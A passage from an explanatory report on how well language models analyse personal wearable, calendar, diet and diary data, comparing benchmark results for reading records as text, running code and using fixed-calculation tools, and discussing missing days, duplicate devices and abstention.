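The team based its other questions on published research instead. It started from 11 studies of consumer wearables and required at least two independent studies to support each relationship it used. Because the studies' cut-offs may not suit other groups of people, the team set its own. Resting heart rate, for example, could count as raised when it was at least 1.5 standard deviations above the person's average for the previous 28 days. The team dropped users whose data gave an ambiguous result.

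Each wrong option also had to contain a specific mistake. For questions about the data, these options included the opposite trend, a neighbouring time window or a figure typical of other people, and the program checked that only one of the ten options was correct. Three language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then reviewed the questions, and people reviewed them afterwards. The same three models later took the test, and the review may have helped them slightly if it removed questions they found confusing.

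This screening makes the answer key more trustworthy, but the questions are more clear-cut than the ones people ask at home. The benchmark left out weak and borderline cases, while someone who wonders whether late meals affect their sleep may be asking about a weak relationship or none.

### Which questions the models got wrong

The Meta team tested 14 models, which read the record as text and wrote out their reasoning before answering. Scores ranged from 19.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, to 72.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 60.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.2%. Writing out the reasoning made a big difference for some models. GPT-5.4's score fell to 33.5% when it had to answer with a single letter.

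Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on questions that required health knowledge than on questions that required only calculation. GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% on the health questions and 45.0% on the calculations. This is a problem for users because they are less likely to notice a wrong average than strange health advice.

| Question type | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
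| Summary of one measure | 77.4% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Number of excursions from the usual range | 74.8% | 76.3% | 94.4% |
| Shape of a trend | 41.0% | 62.8% | 61.5% |
| Most closely related pair of measures | 15.3% | 32.8% | 68.3% |
| Time taken to recover | 37.0% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Predicting one measure from another | 25.8% | 40.5% | 26.1% |

Finding the most closely related pair is hard without code. If each of the ten options names a different pair, and each pair needs a correlation at seven time shifts, the model has to work out 70 correlations over about four weeks of data, which code can do almost instantly.

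The recovery time results are more puzzling, because the three models score almost the same despite differing widely on most other calculations. The best result from any of the 14 was 41.5%. The models may have used a different definition of recovery from the one in the answer key, in which case better arithmetic wouldn't help much. To predict one measure from another, a model has to work out how the two relate in that person and then apply the relationship, so an error at either step makes the answer wrong.

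### Python helped, charts did not

The team then gave GPT-5.4 the same records in different forms.

| What GPT-5.4 received | All questions | Calculation | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, one line per day | 51.2% | 45.0% | 63.5% |
| Comma-separated table (CSV) | 51.5% | 46.2% | 62.2% |
| Text table with summary statistics | 51.9% | 46.7% | 62.4% |
| CSV and a chart | 51.0% | 45.3% | 62.2% |
| A separate chart for each measure | 36.6% | 25.9% | 58.2% |
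| Charts that group measures by range | 34.1% | 24.3% | 53.9% |
| Text, one line per day, with Python | 71.3% | 72.9% | 68.1% |

Python raised the overall score by 20 points and the score on calculations by 28. The gain on health questions was less than 5 points, which makes sense because part of their difficulty is interpretation. On questions that combined two or more measures, the score rose from 45.7% to 76.5%.

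GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had only charts, and adding a chart to the numbers made almost no difference. Individual values are probably hard to read in a chart of up to 500 days, and some questions depend on exact values. People who send a screenshot of their watch app's graphs may therefore be giving the model the data in its least useful form, although this result comes from one model.

The choice of text format also made little difference, and neither did adding summary statistics such as the minimum and maximum. Bolourani and colleagues found that computed statistics could help a great deal. Their statistics probably helped because they answered the question being asked, whereas a year's minimum and maximum don't show how sleep relates to steps in the last four weeks. With Python, the model can compute the statistics that answer the question.

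### Answers from general knowledge

A model can sometimes choose the right answer without using the data. Steps and active calories nearly always rise together. In an early version of *WearableQA*, this pair and a few similar ones were so often the most closely related that models could answer many questions from general knowledge. The team then changed how it generated the questions. In the finished version, removing the wearable data lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 60.2% to 17.3%, so most of its correct answers depended on the data.

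The team also tested directly for reliance on prior belief by asking how strongly two measures were related. In 102 questions, the measures were related by definition, like steps and active calories. In another 29, the relationship was visible only in the person's data, as might be the case for resting heart rate and stress. The team chose equally strong relationships for both groups, so a model that worked from the data should have done about equally well on each.

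GPT-5.4 scored 63.2% on the pairs related by definition and 15.0% on the pairs related only in the data. These percentages appear to be midpoints of confidence intervals, not raw scores, and correspond to 65 correct answers out of 102 and 3 out of 29. Guessing would also get about 3 of those 29 right.

The problem varies greatly between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 87.8% to 36.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 dropped only 4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores of 98.2% and 94.2% correspond to a perfect result on both groups. With 29 questions, the size of each gap is uncertain, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap as large as GPT-5.4's.

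Users can't easily tell when a model is relying on general knowledge, because its answer may be true of most people. Someone who asks how their stress relates to their resting heart rate could get a sensible account of how the two usually relate, presented as a result from their own log. All 29 relationships in this test were strong, so a model that relied on general expectations would have missed a clear pattern in that person's data.

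Python may reduce the problem, given how much it helped GPT-5.4 with questions about two or more measures. But the team didn't report separate Python results for the two groups of pairs, and Python only helps if the model runs the calculation.

### Errors that code leaves in place

GPT-5.4 still got 29% of the questions wrong with Python, and PHIA got 16% of its numerical questions wrong. Some code failures are visible because the program stops with an error. When a user asked about anomalies in their breathing rate, for example, PHIA wrote a program that used a column that didn't exist. Among PHIA's answers to open-ended questions that used code, 19% contained an error like this, compared with 40% for single-step code. PHIA could read the error message and try again, and it recovered in 11% of cases.

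A program can run without an error and still give a wrong answer, for example by using the wrong column or by averaging the entire record when the user asked about the last 30 days. Merrill and colleagues had seven data scientists check for both faults, and for code based on a misreading of the question. PHIA was not statistically significantly better than single-step code on any of the three, although it invented less data. This is a limit on the loop, because the model gets no error message when it makes these mistakes.

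Some columns are easy to misread. PHIA's records include a stress management score on which a higher number is better. A program can correctly calculate the correlation between this score and sleep, but a model that mistakes the score for a stress level will report the relationship backwards. In the same records, "sleep minutes" means time in bed, which is longer than time asleep, so a question about nights under six hours has two reasonable answers.

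The number can also change between the program and the reply. The data scientists' marking guide warns of a model that computes 300 minutes of sleep and reports it as 8.3 hours. (The correct figure is 5 hours. The guide itself has 6.)

Even a correctly calculated and copied statistic may be too weak to support the conclusion drawn from it. In one worked example, which the researchers wrote for PHIA to imitate, the program calculates a correlation of 0.24 between deep sleep and resting heart rate, and the answer is that the user's heart rate tends to rise slightly with more deep sleep. In a 31-day record, two unrelated measures would produce a correlation at least that far from zero almost one time in five.

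### What newer models score

Both tests used models that are now outdated. PHIA's numerical results come from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the strongest models in *WearableQA* predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. No WearableQA scores for these newer models appear to be public yet.

In November 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tested current models on 120 of PHIA's questions. The models were given the record as text and could not write code. Judged by PHIA's answer key, Claude Fable 5.2 got 57% right, GPT-6.2 Astra 54% and Gemini 4 Neon 42%. Some of PHIA's reference answers don't match the wording of their questions, so the team also marked the replies by the literal wording, which raised the scores to 67%, 65% and 43%.

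All of these scores are well above the 22% that Gemini 1.0 Ultra got from text, but below the 74% it got with single-step code. The comparison is rough because the 120 questions are a selection and the older system had worked examples. Still, it suggests that using a better model only partly makes up for not using code on questions like these.

The best of the newest models hardly need code for easier tasks, such as clearly worded questions about six weeks of data. The same team asked 100 questions, each with the dates spelled out, about its simulated 45-day records. Reading the records as text, without code, Claude Fable 5.2 got 98% right and GPT-6.2 Astra 96%. Gemini 4 Neon got 82%, and in all 18 of its failures it reached the output limit before giving an answer. The experiment didn't include records of a year or more.

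The team also tried doing the calculations with code that people had written and tested in advance. A second language model translated each question into one of eight fixed operations, which the code then ran. On PHIA's questions, with answers marked according to the questions' literal wording, accuracy fell from 67% to 52% for Claude Fable 5.2 and from 65% to 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but rose from 43% to 50% for Gemini 4 Neon.

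Across nine models and 1,080 attempts, the most common fault was that a question about how many days met some condition returned only a yes or no, which happened 191 times. In another 108 cases, the question said "heart rate" but meant resting heart rate, and the system refused to release the data because it had permission only for the resting figure. Arithmetic did not cause the failures. After the team fixed the yes-or-no problem, the six open models it retested were about as accurate with the tool as they were reading the record as text. The experiment did not test a current model writing its own code, which is how ChatGPT normally handles a spreadsheet.

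## Missing days, duplicate devices and questions the record cannot answer

Code can add up a column of step counts correctly and still give the wrong number of steps if two devices counted the same walk or a watch sat on its charger for three days. A language model therefore has to detect such faults, decide how to handle them, and sometimes conclude that the question can't be answered from the record.

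### One week of steps, five averages

Suppose someone wears a watch and carries a phone that both count steps. The phone counts only while it is in a pocket, and the watch counts those same steps. A failed sync then loses all the data from Friday to Sunday.

| Day | Watch | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8,200 | 5,100 |
| Tuesday | 7,400 | 3,600 |
| Wednesday | 9,100 | 6,200 |
| Thursday | 7,300 | 3,100 |
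| Friday to Sunday | no data | no data |

The user asks for their average daily steps this week. A program could return at least five different numbers, all with correct arithmetic.

| Calculation | Steps per day |
|---|---|
| Watch only, divided by 4 recorded days | 8,000 |
| Watch only, divided by 7 days | 4,571 |
| Watch plus phone, divided by 4 days | 12,500 |
| Watch plus phone, divided by 7 days | 7,143 |
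| Plain average of the column, with one row per device per day | 6,250 |

Only the first is a sensible average of the recorded days. The fourth is probably the hardest to catch, because the double counting and the empty days partly cancel out, so the number looks ordinary. One line of code would return the fifth if the export has a separate row for each device.

The average of 8,000 covers only the four recorded days. If the person took between 2,000 and 15,000 steps on each of the three missing days, the true average for the week is between 5,429 and 11,000. The missing days include the whole weekend, when people often move more or less than on workdays. If the user asks for the week's total, the best answer is that it is unknown, but at least 32,000 if the watch counted correctly.

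Wrong dates can cause similar errors. If an export gives times in UTC, the international reference time, an 8 p.m. walk in New York on a Tuesday in January appears at 1 a.m. on Wednesday. If a program splits records at midnight, sleep from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. becomes a one-hour piece and a seven-hour piece, and a count of nights under six hours may include the one-hour piece.

### Faults planted in tables

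*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Google benchmark, tests whether models notice such faults. Twelve data science experts collected public tables, including one of Fitbit activity, cleaned them, and wrote questions with computable answers. The team then wrote programs that planted one kind of fault at a time in at most 10% of a table's rows. Each fault affected data needed for the question, so a model that ignored it would get a wrong answer or none. The correct answers came from a repaired table, in which the program had either restored the damaged value from other cells or removed the row.

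The table below shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the nine models, all of which could run code.

| Planted fault | Example | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.1 | 84.9 | 100 |
| Missing value | An empty cell | 37.7 | 73.6 | 50.9 |
| Bad value | −1, 9999 or "TEST" | 41.5 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Outlier | A resting heart rate of 220 | 60.4 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
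| Inconsistent format | "22 lbs" and "weight = 22" | 73.6 | 73.6 | 79.2 |
| Inconsistent logic | An end time before the start time | 30.4 | 44.6 | 41.1 |

All three models did worst on inconsistent logic. This fault is the hardest to see because each cell can look normal on its own, and the contradiction appears only when the model compares cells. For example, a run could plausibly last 60 minutes or burn five calories, but a 60-minute run would burn far more than five.

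These scores may overstate how well the models do in ordinary use, because the models were prompted to look for all five kinds of fault, and few people who upload a sleep log will ask for that. But the scoring was strict, and a model got no credit for handling a fault in a different but defensible way.

Running code raised o4-mini's score on clean tables from 83% to 100%, but its score on tables with missing values rose only from 49.1% to 50.9%, and its score on tables with bad values fell slightly. Gu and colleagues saw models use code to apply a generic routine, such as dropping every row with an empty cell, without working out what was wrong. Dropping a row is fine when it can't be repaired, but when a run has a time and an average speed, the model could calculate the missing distance and keep the run. With code, o4-mini got 67.6% right when it had to drop rows and 44.8% when it had to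 work out a value from other cells.

Using code did keep the models' accuracy roughly level as tables grew, whereas accuracy without code fell almost to zero on tables of 16,000 tokens.

### Knowing where the fault is

In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could cope with faults in a table once somebody pointed them out. For 154 of the faulty tables, people checked the data by hand and identified the faults that mattered to the question. Three models (Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini) then answered from the faulty table, the same table with the faults marked, and a repaired version.

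Marking the faults made only a small and statistically uncertain difference, even though the prompt included instructions to correct each marked value if possible and otherwise leave out the row. With code, the models scored 39.0 to 59.1 points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones. Neither study added duplicate devices to its data, but the result suggests that deleting the phone's rows from a step log before uploading it would help more than adding a note that the phone and watch overlap.

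The order of the rows also affected accuracy, although it didn't change the correct answers. When reading the table as text, GPT-5 Mini found every relevant faulty row 43.9% of the time when those rows were near the top and 60.6% when they were near the bottom. The other two models also did better when the rows were near the bottom, by about 12 points. All three were less likely to find every relevant faulty row when those rows were scattered. Most personal logs are in date order, so in a file that starts with the earliest day, a model may be more likely to miss an old fault than a recent one.

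Zhang and colleagues used this finding to improve the results. They had a model inspect five shuffled copies of the table, pooled the suspected faults, and gave the model detailed instructions for checking and handling them. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 18.5 points across five models, though one model's gain could be due to chance. None of the five is among the strongest models now available.

A user would see no error message in most of these cases. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined "silent errors", where an AI system completes a data analysis and delivers a wrong result without any sign of trouble. An existing system, DS-STAR, made silent errors in 41.8% of the substantive results it delivered. The paper's own system, also called RADAR but unrelated to the benchmark, lowered the rate to 28.1%. The tasks came from general data-analysis benchmarks, so the rates for a simple step log could be quite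 different.

### Rules written in advance

One alternative is to clean the data without the model. AskWearables, the system of fixed calculations that Kodathala and colleagues tested on PHIA's questions, applies the same rules to every record. The three researchers had an interest in the outcome because they work for Sports Vision AI, the company that built AskWearables.

When two devices report the same measure on the same day, AskWearables uses one rather than adding them together. It gives priority to a device with enough data that day, then follows a fixed order of watch first, ring or band next, and phone last. For the week above, it would use the watch from Monday to Thursday and ignore the phone. The total would therefore leave out any steps that the phone counted while the watch was charging.

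AskWearables decides whether a day has enough data by comparing the hours that contain readings with the hours it expects, 12 for steps and 16 for heart rate. A day with less than 60% of the expected hours doesn't count towards the user's baseline. AskWearables never fills gaps with estimates. It assigns each night's sleep to the day the person woke up, and uses the local time where the reading was taken, so a flight doesn't split a night in two.

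A personal baseline consists of the median and interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the values) over the last 28 days with enough data. It requires at least 14 such days from the same device, so the baseline starts again when the user changes watch. Restarting avoids false jumps like the one Fowler saw in his heart-rate chart, but leaves the user without a baseline for at least two weeks.

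AskWearables calls a value inside the middle half "within usual". A value outside that range is "slightly" above or below usual if it is up to half the range's width away, "moderately" if it is up to one and a half widths away, and "far" if it is beyond that. For someone whose middle half runs from 6.5 to 7.5 hours of sleep, 6.2 hours is slightly below usual, 5.5 is moderately below and 4.5 is far below.

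These labels can sound more serious than they are. By definition, half of a person's ordinary nights fall outside the middle half. If their sleep follows a bell curve, about one ordinary night in 12 will be "moderately below usual" and fewer than one in 100 will be "far" from usual in either direction. A model that treats every moderately short night as a finding will therefore report many ordinary nights.

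### Nine models and ten synthetic people

To compare this approach with others, Kodathala and colleagues used their 45-day records of ten simulated people. The generator stored what each person did separately from what their devices recorded. One person had clean data, and most of the others had a problem such as duplicate step counts, missing days, a change of watch or a flight across time zones. The researchers asked ten questions about each person, 100 in all.

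Each of nine models answered every question in three ways. In the first, the prompt contained the whole record. In the second, the model could use tools to fetch any measure for any dates. In the third, it queried AskWearables, where a second language model chose the calculation and previously tested code ran it. AskWearables then returned a short result with warnings about gaps or changes of device. The last two columns below cover the five questions whose only correct answer was "unknown".

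| Model | Whole record, % correct | Open tools, % correct | AskWearables, % correct | "Unknown" from whole record | "Unknown" with AskWearables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 44 | 98 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 72 | 68 | 95 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 72 | 65 | 94 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78 | 94 | 99 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91 | 88 | 95 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
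| gpt-oss-120b | 92 | 91 | 92 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 82 | 87 | 98 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96 | 99 | 100 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Overall accuracy was 83% with the whole record, 82% with open tools and 97% with AskWearables. The gain from AskWearables over the whole record was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 18.

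About half of that gain depends on which questions are counted. In 37 attempts with the whole record, the model reached its output limit before answering, and leaving those questions out reduces the gain to 11 points. Another question, about whether heart-rate variability had changed over four weeks, favoured AskWearables. The correct answer was set to "flat" for everyone without a built-in trend, which nearly matches AskWearables' own rule of reporting a trend only when the slope clearly exceeds the noise. Leaving that question out as well reduces the gain to 7 points, with an interval from 5 to 10.

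Most of the remaining gain came from the weaker models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had almost no room to improve, and the study couldn't detect a difference for either. Part of the weaker models' gain may also have come from the second language model, which was more capable than some of the models it helped.

Missing data lowered accuracy more than duplicates did. Given the whole record, the nine models together answered 84% of questions correctly for the person with clean data, 80% for the one with duplicate steps, 74% for the one with missing days and 73% for the one whose last three days never synced. The flight and the clock change made almost no difference, perhaps because the models received daily figures and didn't have to assign readings to dates. Each percentage covers one synthetic person and ten questions, so small differences between them mean little.

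Duplicates could still produce large errors. One person took 7,409 steps on a day when their phone and another device recorded many of the same steps. The model gpt-oss-120b added the two devices' counts together and answered 11,405. With AskWearables, the model gave the right number.

### The same question five times

Fowler saw his grades change from one request to the next but did not report how often. Kodathala and colleagues measured repeatability by asking six open models 20 questions five times each. The questions covered each synthetic person's average sleep and whether they had recently slept less than usual.

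With the whole record in the prompt, the models gave exactly the same answer all five times on 49% of questions. They were correct all five times on 70%. This figure is higher because slightly different averages could both count as correct. The two figures were 86% and 88% with AskWearables, and 49% and 60% with open tools.

Llama 3.3 70B went from answering 7 of 20 questions with full consistency to answering all 20 that way. gpt-oss-120b was fully consistent on 13 in both cases, but the number it always got right fell from 19 to 14. Fixed code returns the same result for the same calculation, but the second model may choose a different calculation, and the answering model may interpret the same result differently.

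Some variation is normal because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Kodathala and colleagues cite research showing that answers can vary even with that randomness turned off, because of rounding and the way servers process requests in batches. Their own test covered only two simple kinds of question and none of the three strongest models, so it doesn't show how much a current ChatGPT would vary on something as open-ended as a health grade.

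### A correct warning, ignored

One question was about total steps over seven days, but the data for the person with missing days covered only four of them. AskWearables returned the partial total, 29,680, with a warning that the true total was unknown. Mistral Small 3.1 correctly answered "unknown". Llama 3.3 70B received the same result and warning but answered 29,680.

This was the most common kind of error with AskWearables. Still, the warnings seemed to help on the synthetic data. The nine models together correctly answered "unknown" 31 out of 45 times with the whole record and 41 times with AskWearables. Unnecessary abstentions also rose, from 2 to 11 of the 756 attempts where "unknown" was not an acceptable answer.

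The result was the opposite on real people's records. The team put 152 questions about 16 Fitbit users to the six open models. The only correct answer to eight of the questions was "unknown". The models abstained in 12 of 48 attempts at these questions when they had the whole record, and in only 3 of 48 with AskWearables. Where days were missing, models using the tool tended to report whatever number it returned. The tool came with instructions to rely on its numbers, which may have contributed.

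On these records, AskWearables raised the overall accuracy of the four weaker models by 12 to 21 points, but lowered that of gpt-oss-20b from 91% to 80% and gpt-oss-120b from 90% to 82%. A revised version did better, though the team wrote it after seeing these results.

### What abstention costs

With AskWearables, the models answered "unknown" 84% of the time on 60 of PHIA's questions outside its range of calculations, compared with 48% when they had the whole record. But they were less accurate on 120 questions that AskWearables should have been able to answer, at 50% compared with 56% with the whole record.

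The 84% is less impressive than it sounds because 26 of the 60 questions had answers that a program could have computed from the record, such as a median or a standard deviation. AskWearables doesn't offer those calculations, but telling a user that their median sleep can't be known is still false. The scoring treated "unknown" as correct for all 60 questions, and it marked models wrong when they worked out the right number from the whole record, which happened in 54 attempts. Crediting those attempts would raise the whole-record figure from 48% to 58%.

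Whether a model should guess depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining scores zero. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points from answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above one half. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold rises to three quarters. If a test counts only correct answers, guessing can't lower a model's score, so a model that always guesses will look better than one that admits ignorance.

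Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience*, a test that penalises wrong answers, for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The questions cover general facts, not anyone's personal log.

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and non-answers. The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

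The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, more than any other model, but its net score of 67 (correct minus wrong) implies that it answered about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%.

Although Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on general facts, it correctly answered "unknown" to all five unanswerable questions about the synthetic records in every condition. Missing data is visible in a table, unlike a gap in the model's general knowledge. Kodathala and colleagues had also told every model to answer "unknown" if the data couldn't support a reliable answer. Most people who upload a log give no such instruction, and the study didn't test the models without it.

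## Diaries, meals, calendars and phone use

A program can add up the steps exported from a watch once someone has dealt with the duplicates and gaps. Apps don't export counts of Italian meals or arguments with a brother, so a language model first has to recognise these events in calendar entries, emails or diary text. At this stage it can miss an event, misread it or count it twice.

### Calendars, mail and purchases

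*Recursive Question Understanding for Complex Question Answering over Heterogeneous Personal Data* (Christmann and Weikum, 2025) presents PerQA, a benchmark built to test this. Christmann and Weikum's colleagues invented 20 people by filling in questionnaires about family, work, travel and tastes. The two researchers then generated about 40,000 events for each person. More than 80% of these are songs played, and the rest include workouts, films, purchases, calendar entries, emails and social media posts. The benchmark has 3,567 unique questions. Their correct answers come from a tidy database of the same events, which is hidden from the tested systems.

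Some questions, such as "Which song did I listen to the most during my last trip?", depend on a second event. A system has to work out when the trip began and ended, perhaps from an email and a calendar entry, and then count only the songs played between those dates. If it gets the return date wrong, it can name the wrong song even if it counts correctly. *PerQA* (2026), a later conference paper on the benchmark, reports that a large fraction of the questions include a condition about time.

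Another question is "How often did I eat Italian food after playing football?" In the example data, a calendar entry on 11 October and a social media post on 12 October describe the same match, so a simple count would include it twice. The only clue to the cuisine is an email that mentions a pizza oven.

Christmann and Weikum compared three methods, all using GPT-4o:

- **Retrieval:** a search finds entries that seem to match the question, and the model answers from those.
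- **Single query:** the model writes one database query, a form of code execution.
- **ReQAP:** their own system splits the question into parts. It finds the relevant events, uses a small language model to fill in missing fields such as "cuisine" from the text, and then matches and counts the events with ordinary database operations.

| Question type | Retrieval, % correct | Single query, % correct | ReQAP, % correct |
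|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 14.9 | 31.9 | 38.6 |
| Ranking, such as the most-played song | 16.7 | 44.0 | 52.9 |
| Condition about time | 12.9 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Total, count or average | 13.0 | 22.8 | 29.6 |
| Linking two kinds of event | 7.3 | 17.6 | 23.6 |

Retrieval did badly because many answers depend on hundreds of entries, which in some cases didn't fit into the model's context window. Better search alone wouldn't be enough. *PersonaBench* (Tan et al., 2025) found that models struggled with questions about the private documents of invented people even when they had all the documents.

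ReQAP's biggest advantage came from turning text into fields. In a separate test with a smaller model, its accuracy fell from 39.6% to 13.8% when it could use only the fields already in the data. Of 50 wrong answers that Christmann and Weikum examined, half came from a bad plan, 28% from finding the wrong events and 22% from misreading the text. ReQAP also merges entries only if their times overlap, so it would apparently fail to merge a match with a post written about it the next day.

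Twenty students then ran a small version of ReQAP on their laptops, using their own data exported from services such as Apple, Netflix and Spotify. They judged about 28% of the answers to their questions fully correct. Of their 400 questions, 376 had the same structure as a question in PerQA, so the benchmark's questions are probably reasonably similar to those people ask.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the models people use now would perform. The leaderboard on the project's website, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *The ReQAP Method*, still lists only these three methods.

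PerQA is also easier than real life because its calendar entries describe events that its invented people actually attended, whereas real calendars often include cancelled dinners and missed gym sessions. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) describes a benchmark for this problem, with five accounts of the same 30 days, including a planner, a daily self-report and a device log. The planner can be optimistic, the self-report biased and the device log incomplete, and a system may decline to answer. If someone gives ChatGPT only their calendar and asks how often they exercised last month, it can at best count the sessions they planned.

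### Meals and moods in a database

*LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses about a month of real diet, sleep, activity and emotion records from each of 100 people. The researchers generated 22,573 questions and wrote programs to compute the answers. About 40% of the questions compare several people, which someone analysing their own log would rarely do.

The best of the 13 models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 58.9% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained the relevant records. Eleven of the 13 did worse when they wrote a database query to fetch the records first, and the queries often returned too little. GPT-4o's queries fetched all the necessary evidence only about 36% of the time, but when they did, it answered 96% of the questions correctly. Code helped much more in the wearable tests, where the data was in one or two tables and the model didn't have to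 combine records of meals, moods and nights from several.

Tian and colleagues built LifeAgent, an agent that breaks a question into steps, fetches records for each step and uses prewritten tools for the arithmetic. On the six hardest groups of questions, it averaged 40.2%, compared with 7.7% for plain prompting and 9.4% for a single query. All three methods used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that scored 40.5% on the whole benchmark with plain prompting. The 32-point gain over plain prompting was therefore measured with a weak model on the hardest questions, and a stronger model might gain much less.

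The team also tried simpler questions of the form "How was my [indicator] this week?", again with the small model.

| Records needed | Plain prompting, % correct | Single query, % correct | LifeAgent, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 40.2 | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| Sleep | 38.9 | 39.6 | 71.5 |
| Emotion | 49.7 | 60.5 | 79.7 |
| Diet | 27.3 | 17.1 | 49.3 |
| All four | 36.2 | 40.2 | 70.1 |

Finding the right records was the main difficulty in these questions. LifeAgent's average fell from 69.8% to 33.8% without its retrieval tools, but only to 66.4% without its calculation tools.

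Every method did worst on diet, even though Tian and colleagues had dealt with missing and abnormal values before writing the questions. Food logs kept at home are messier. Li and Epstein (2026) point out in *Supporting The Many Lives of Personal Data with Rebite* that typed logs are often incomplete and that portions are hard to judge from photos.

The Rebite app uses GPT-4o to identify the food in a meal photo and estimate its nutrients. It then looks the foods up in a US government database and recalculates the figures. The database lists the calories in 100 grams of pasta, but the model still has to estimate how much pasta is on the plate. If the plate holds 150 grams and the model estimates 100, every nutrient figure for the pasta will be a third too low. Users who know the correct quantity can enter it themselves.

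Rebite also reinterprets old meals when the user's goal changes, for example from losing weight to controlling blood sugar. Li and Epstein argue that the recorded values must stay fixed, because otherwise the user can't tell whether the app has reinterpreted the meal or changed its record of what was eaten. A chatbot given the same photo on two occasions may make a new estimate of the portion each time. Li and Epstein tried the app with 21 people for a week to learn how users dealt with changing goals, not to test whether the nutrient estimates were right.

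### Phone use and location

Phones record behaviour in small fragments: an app opens, the screen locks, the Wi-Fi connection drops. Choube, Le and colleagues (2025), in *GLOSS*, built a system that answers open questions about such data, combined with readings from a Garmin watch. It calls GPT-4o repeatedly, with a different job each time:

1. One agent writes a plan, or stops if the available data can't answer the question.
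2. A second decides what information to request.
3. Others select the relevant data sources, then write and run code.
4. Another describes the results in words, and a further one uses them to revise a draft answer.
5. A supervising agent decides whether the draft is good enough or the system needs to fetch more, up to a limit of five rounds.
6. The last agent presents the answer in the form the user asked for.

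Seven researchers wrote 122 questions, and the team applied each one to two people's data. Choube and colleagues compared GLOSS with retrieval of stored passages, in which GPT-4o reads text descriptions of the sensor data. GLOSS answered 87.9% of a sample of factual questions correctly and retrieval 29.3%. (The paper gives the sample size as 60, but the percentages fit 51 and 17 correct answers out of 58.)

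One failure shows the weakness of retrieval. When asked how many steps a person took while connected to Wi-Fi, the retrieval system found three short stretches of walking and added them up to 419 steps. It also treated "not connected" as the name of a network. GLOSS analysed the whole day's data and got 9,325.

GLOSS gave the same answer in all three runs for only 66.2% of 210 questions, though retrieval did worse, at 52.9%. Choube and colleagues attribute the inconsistency mainly to ambiguous questions. For example, when asked on which day a person had the highest mobility, GLOSS used step counts in one run and distance between GPS points in another.

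This doesn't lower the accuracy score, because the marker checked whether each answer was correct given the method GLOSS had chosen. Two different answers to the same question could therefore both count as correct. The 87.9% measures how well GLOSS carried out its own interpretation of a question, which may not be the one the user had in mind.

Sometimes the interpretation is poor. In an example chosen to illustrate its logic, GLOSS inferred that a person preferred calling to texting because they had spent 37 hours and 37 minutes on calls in six days, and under 13 hours in messaging apps. But a text takes seconds to write, so someone could send dozens of texts for every call and still spend more time on calls. The total is also more than six hours of calls a day, which is possible, but an analyst would want to check the log for a call whose end was not recorded.

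### What a model can lose in a diary

There is much less evidence on diaries than on wearables. The most useful test would be to have people rate their mood when they write an entry, then compare those ratings with a model's. Agreement with a human coder is a weaker test because the coder also has only the text. If someone writes "Leftovers, early night" after a good day, the model and the coder may agree that the entry is neutral, and both would be wrong about how the writer felt.

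*A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (Harry, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2026) used data from 458 students who wore Oura rings for a year and answered a question every two weeks about what concerned them most. Their replies had a median length of three words. The topic of the worry had no consistent link with the ring's sleep and activity data. Emotional tone showed more links, but none were statistically significant after correction for the number of relationships tested. The team analysed the replies with word lists and older language models, and compared the text with the ring data, so the study can't show how well a chatbot reads mood.

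Harry and colleagues also acknowledge that their question brings out worry and distress. A model that read a year of these notes as a diary would probably describe an anxious person, even if the student had been happy most of the time. The same goes for someone who writes only on bad days.

Three other errors are easier to see in a small diary, such as the ten invented entries below. The diarist rated their mood each day from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

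| Day | Entry | Mood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran before work. Pasta for dinner. | 4 |
| 2 | Quiet day, slept well. | 4 |
| 3 | Head pounding after lunch. Early night. | 3 |
| 4 | Long meeting, then cinema with Ana. | 4 |
| 5 | Awful row with Tom about the money. He shouted, I cried, and I slammed the door so hard that the glass cracked. I can't stop replaying it. | 1 |
| 6 | Laundry. Rang Mum. | 4 |
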